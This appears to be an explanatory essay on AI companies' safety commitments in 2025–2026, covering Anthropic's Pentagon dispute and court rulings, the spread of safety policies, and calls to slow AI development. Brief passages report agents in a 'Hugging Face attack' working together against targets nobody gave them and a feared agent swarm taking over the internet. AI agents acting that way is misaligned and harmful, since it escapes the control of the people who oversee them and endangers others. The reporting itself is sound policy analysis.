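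In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

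Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Scientific American reported that a senior official had already told Axios the administration would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price".

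Amodei refused publicly on February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

His refusal was narrower than many summaries suggest. By "fully autonomous weapons" he meant those that select and attack targets with no human involved. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence once AI was reliable enough. He offered to help the Pentagon with the research. The limit on autonomous weapons could therefore expire as the technology improves. The surveillance limit protected only people in the United States, and he supported lawful intelligence work abroad.

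### Should a supplier decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The government's case is that elected leaders, not an unelected executive like Amodei, should decide how to defend the country within the law, because voters and courts can hold them to account. An army also can't plan well if a supplier might object halfway through an operation.

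Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. A commander would have good reason to dislike having to call the company for an exception. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage rules, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael cited.

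Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. If an agency bought such records on ten million people, its analysts could never read them all, but an AI system could use them to profile each person. If buying the records is legal, a contract that allows any lawful use may also allow this profiling, unless it has a separate clause like the one OpenAI added.

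Anthropic was only declining to sell something, which leaves Congress and the Pentagon as free as before if other suppliers are available. A defender of the Pentagon could object that Congress should fix an outdated law and that a company shouldn't write its own. That objection would be much stronger if Claude were the only model good enough for the job, but Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

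The government's punishment of Anthropic is hard to justify, because the Pentagon could have protected itself from a supplier it disliked by ending the contract. Instead, on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

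### Two courts disagree

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3 under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a separate court, and filed both cases on March 9.

In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. On August 27 she ruled that they violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process. She also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers.

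Lin based much of this on how the Pentagon had behaved. Its whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Hegseth had announced the designation. In the memo, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. When Anthropic showed that it had no way to do this, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

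That email is awkward for the government, but it also leaves unclear what Anthropic would have signed. The company held out under the ultimatum, though it was still exchanging draft wording with the Pentagon a week after its public refusal. Nobody outside the talks can say whether the final drafts kept both limits intact or weakened them with exceptions.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in a 2–1 ruling on September 25. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

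The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The law covers suppliers that might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority decided that manipulating can simply mean controlling, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would be a risk.

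CCIA, a technology trade group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is fair. If the ruling stands, it could also affect Google and OpenAI. A company might be designated a risk if its software blocked a use its contract forbade, but not if it never enforced the contract's limits.

According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government also planned to appeal Lin's judgment. No settlement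 was known by early December, so one designation was void and the other still stood.

Neither court ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. Even a complete victory would therefore protect Anthropic from punishment but not bring the Pentagon back as a customer.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic risked far more than its $200 million agreement. It told Lin that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. More than a hundred business customers had told it they were worried about the designation, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

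The damage is harder to measure. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News. The government told Lin that the company's value had risen and its federal contracts had not yet ended. She replied that this was because she had blocked the measures. Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly in the November listing, so the dispute did not ruin the company. But Amodei could not have known in February that a judge would intervene a month later or that the risk would not deter investors.

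The refusal also won Anthropic some support from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google who, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief on its side in the Washington case.

The Pentagon managed without Claude, though the switch took longer than planned. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the last classified work would soon move off Anthropic's models. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean news story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of the project Google left in 2018. Palantir's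 technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an interest in reassuring his main customer, but there have been no reports of serious disruption.

Anthropic's limits kept its own models out of these uses, as far as anyone can tell, but did not stop the Pentagon from getting similar technology elsewhere. The same thing had happened with Maven. Whether the military now does anything Anthropic would have refused depends on Google's and OpenAI's contracts, which the public can't inspect in full.

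The size of the potential loss does not explain why the companies behaved differently. Alphabet could have afforded to lose Pentagon business more easily than Anthropic could, and it had turned down such work in 2018, when its staff revolted. By 2025 its leaders no longer believed in the old pledge. OpenAI's leaders wanted the contract and thought they could keep their limits under it. Amodei did not think he could keep Anthropic's limits that way, and he was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

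No ethics board or similar body is known to have decided any of these cases. DeepMind's confidential board did not preserve the 2014 ban, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet appointed a majority of the company's directors when Amodei refused the Pentagon. The decision to refuse rested with Anthropic's management, which could also abandon the company's promises. On February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published the new safety policy that dropped its promise to pause.

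## Did these companies make the rest of the industry safer or faster?

They probably did both. By the end of 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety policies, and California had passed a law requiring them. But DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also drew money and talent into a race to build AGI. In 2026 their leaders asked governments to help slow that race, but by early December Congress had not passed a law to slow it.

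### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could improve its rivals' behaviour if it was successful enough for them to copy. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and governments can oversee the industry better if Anthropic tells the public what it knows about the risks. Rivals may also have to become more careful in order to hire the researchers they want.

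In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes using hiring to pressure other companies. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few conversations, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the companies or the practices, so his claim is hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some applicants praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

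Giving outside evaluators more access may be a recent example of the race to the top. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let them work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced a similar arrangement. But OpenAI had other reasons to do this, as California sued it the same day over the Hugging Face attack.

### How safety policies spread

The evidence on written safety policies is better. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish similar policies.

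Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver. Six signatories had published no safety framework, among them France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

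Lawmakers then borrowed from the companies' approach to safety. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that California's AI safety law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act rely on companies' own evaluations and safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers of the most powerful models for a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes the consensus as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies".

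Anthropic deserves part of the credit because it showed that a leading company could adopt such a policy and stay in business, which made it easier for legislators to require one. But METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Google helped make the policies normal by adopting them early. DeepMind's original ethics board can't have set much of an example, since nobody outside the company knew what it did.

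The policies' effect on safety is less clear, since companies still decide much of what they promise, even under California's law. Anthropic's example can also lead rivals to promise less. If rivals copied its policy in 2023, some may also have noticed when, in 2026, it dropped its promise to pause.

### How each company led to the next

The opposing argument is that much of the race came from founders who did not trust existing laboratories with AGI and built their own. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman and Musk started OpenAI the next year partly to keep Google from controlling AGI. Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take AI's dangers seriously enough, according to Lawfare, and founded Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

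Each new company also sped up the others. Google merged its two AI laboratories soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Anthropic has raised more than $250 billion. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit people who might otherwise have refused to make AI more powerful.

All three companies have pointed to their rivals to justify weaker safeguards: Anthropic when it dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI when it removed its profit cap, and Google in its rules for releasing risky models. Yet several of the most important rivals exist because founders worried about AI safety started them. The most damaging part of this argument is that, if it is right, these founders helped create the competition that made their own promises too hard to keep.

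Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and adds that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason for Anthropic to push less hard to be first.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Anthropic has described its work as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful companies should be among the leaders. A good deal of evidence supports this. Google already had an AI team when it bought DeepMind, and Facebook had offered DeepMind more money. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, other companies would probably still have raced to build powerful AI, perhaps with fewer people involved who worried about catastrophe.

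But this shows only that someone would have built powerful AI eventually. The companies could still have made it arrive a few years sooner. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even one or two more years of safety research before AI reaches critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk". By his reasoning, the companies may have greatly increased the risk if they brought those levels forward by a year or two.

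Amodei's possible answer is that time is more useful now than it was before. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, getting to today's models early did little harm as long as developers slow down now. However, governments could have used the earlier years to write laws and train inspectors, and Amodei himself has suggested that political institutions move slowly, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

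Nobody can measure how much these companies sped up the industry without knowing when Google would have released a chatbot without pressure from ChatGPT, and how much investors would then have spent. We can't rerun the past decade to find out. The same events also had both good and bad effects. ChatGPT set off a commercial race, but it also got governments to take AI seriously, and without it there might have been no Seoul summit.

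People's conclusions therefore depend heavily on how dangerous they think AI is. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, so it matters a lot whether the leading companies are careful. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", in which case getting rivals to adopt them would not make up for a faster race. There is fairly direct evidence that OpenAI sped up Google, but the evidence that any of the three companies made rivals safer is mostly about what those rivals published, and much less about what they gave up.

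### The calls to slow down

In 2026 the companies' leaders used their standing to ask for outside help. In July, Hassabis proposed that the US government set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body could later become stricter and coordinate a slowdown. Critics objected that reviewing models before release would miss those that companies use only internally, and that Hassabis had not explained what should happen if a model proved dangerous.

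On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 the next (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who included senior executives, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not demand an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, and Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

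Amodei went further on September 12, writing that companies had to slow down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how agents could work together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He proposed that evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the whole turnaround as taking nine hours.

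The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

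On November 30, Amodei published an outline for legislation. He suggested risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The wait would limit a company to roughly four to six generations of models a year, however quickly its AI could build them. Under his outline, the government could also block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and that Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control.

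### Regulatory capture?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small companies can't. If audits cost $20 million a year, for instance, Anthropic could easily afford them, but a startup with $10 million would have to close.

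How serious this problem is depends on which companies the law covers. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has a point, because as computing gets cheaper, more startups will cross a fixed threshold every year. Lawmakers could solve much of this by raising the threshold over time. A compulsory wait between generations would mostly hurt the companies that build the most powerful models, including Anthropic.

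In September, Sacks also said that the laboratories could slow down on their own if they thought they should, and that product liability would punish those that caused harm (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

The companies reply that it doesn't work for one of them to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each laboratory gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3. A law that took 2 points from any laboratory that raced would make slowing down the better choice for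 both.

This explains how a leader can drop a promise to act alone and sincerely ask for a law that binds everyone. The difference is also convenient for Anthropic, which would have lost its place in the market if it had paused alone, whereas Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Anthropic had issued an earlier warning days after filing confidentially for its stock-market listing, and sceptics read the warning as business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

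Companies also risk little by asking for regulation while the government is refusing it, so what they do in the meantime is better evidence of their sincerity. Amodei says Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. That is a real sacrifice, though far smaller than the pause, possibly of several years, that the old policy might have required. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Companies usually lobby for the opposite. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still accepted that a federal law could override state laws on the safety matters the federal law covered.

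### What became law

Congress had enacted none of this by early December 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

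The California and New York laws rely on companies telling the public what they are doing, and do not impose the waiting period Amodei wants. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.
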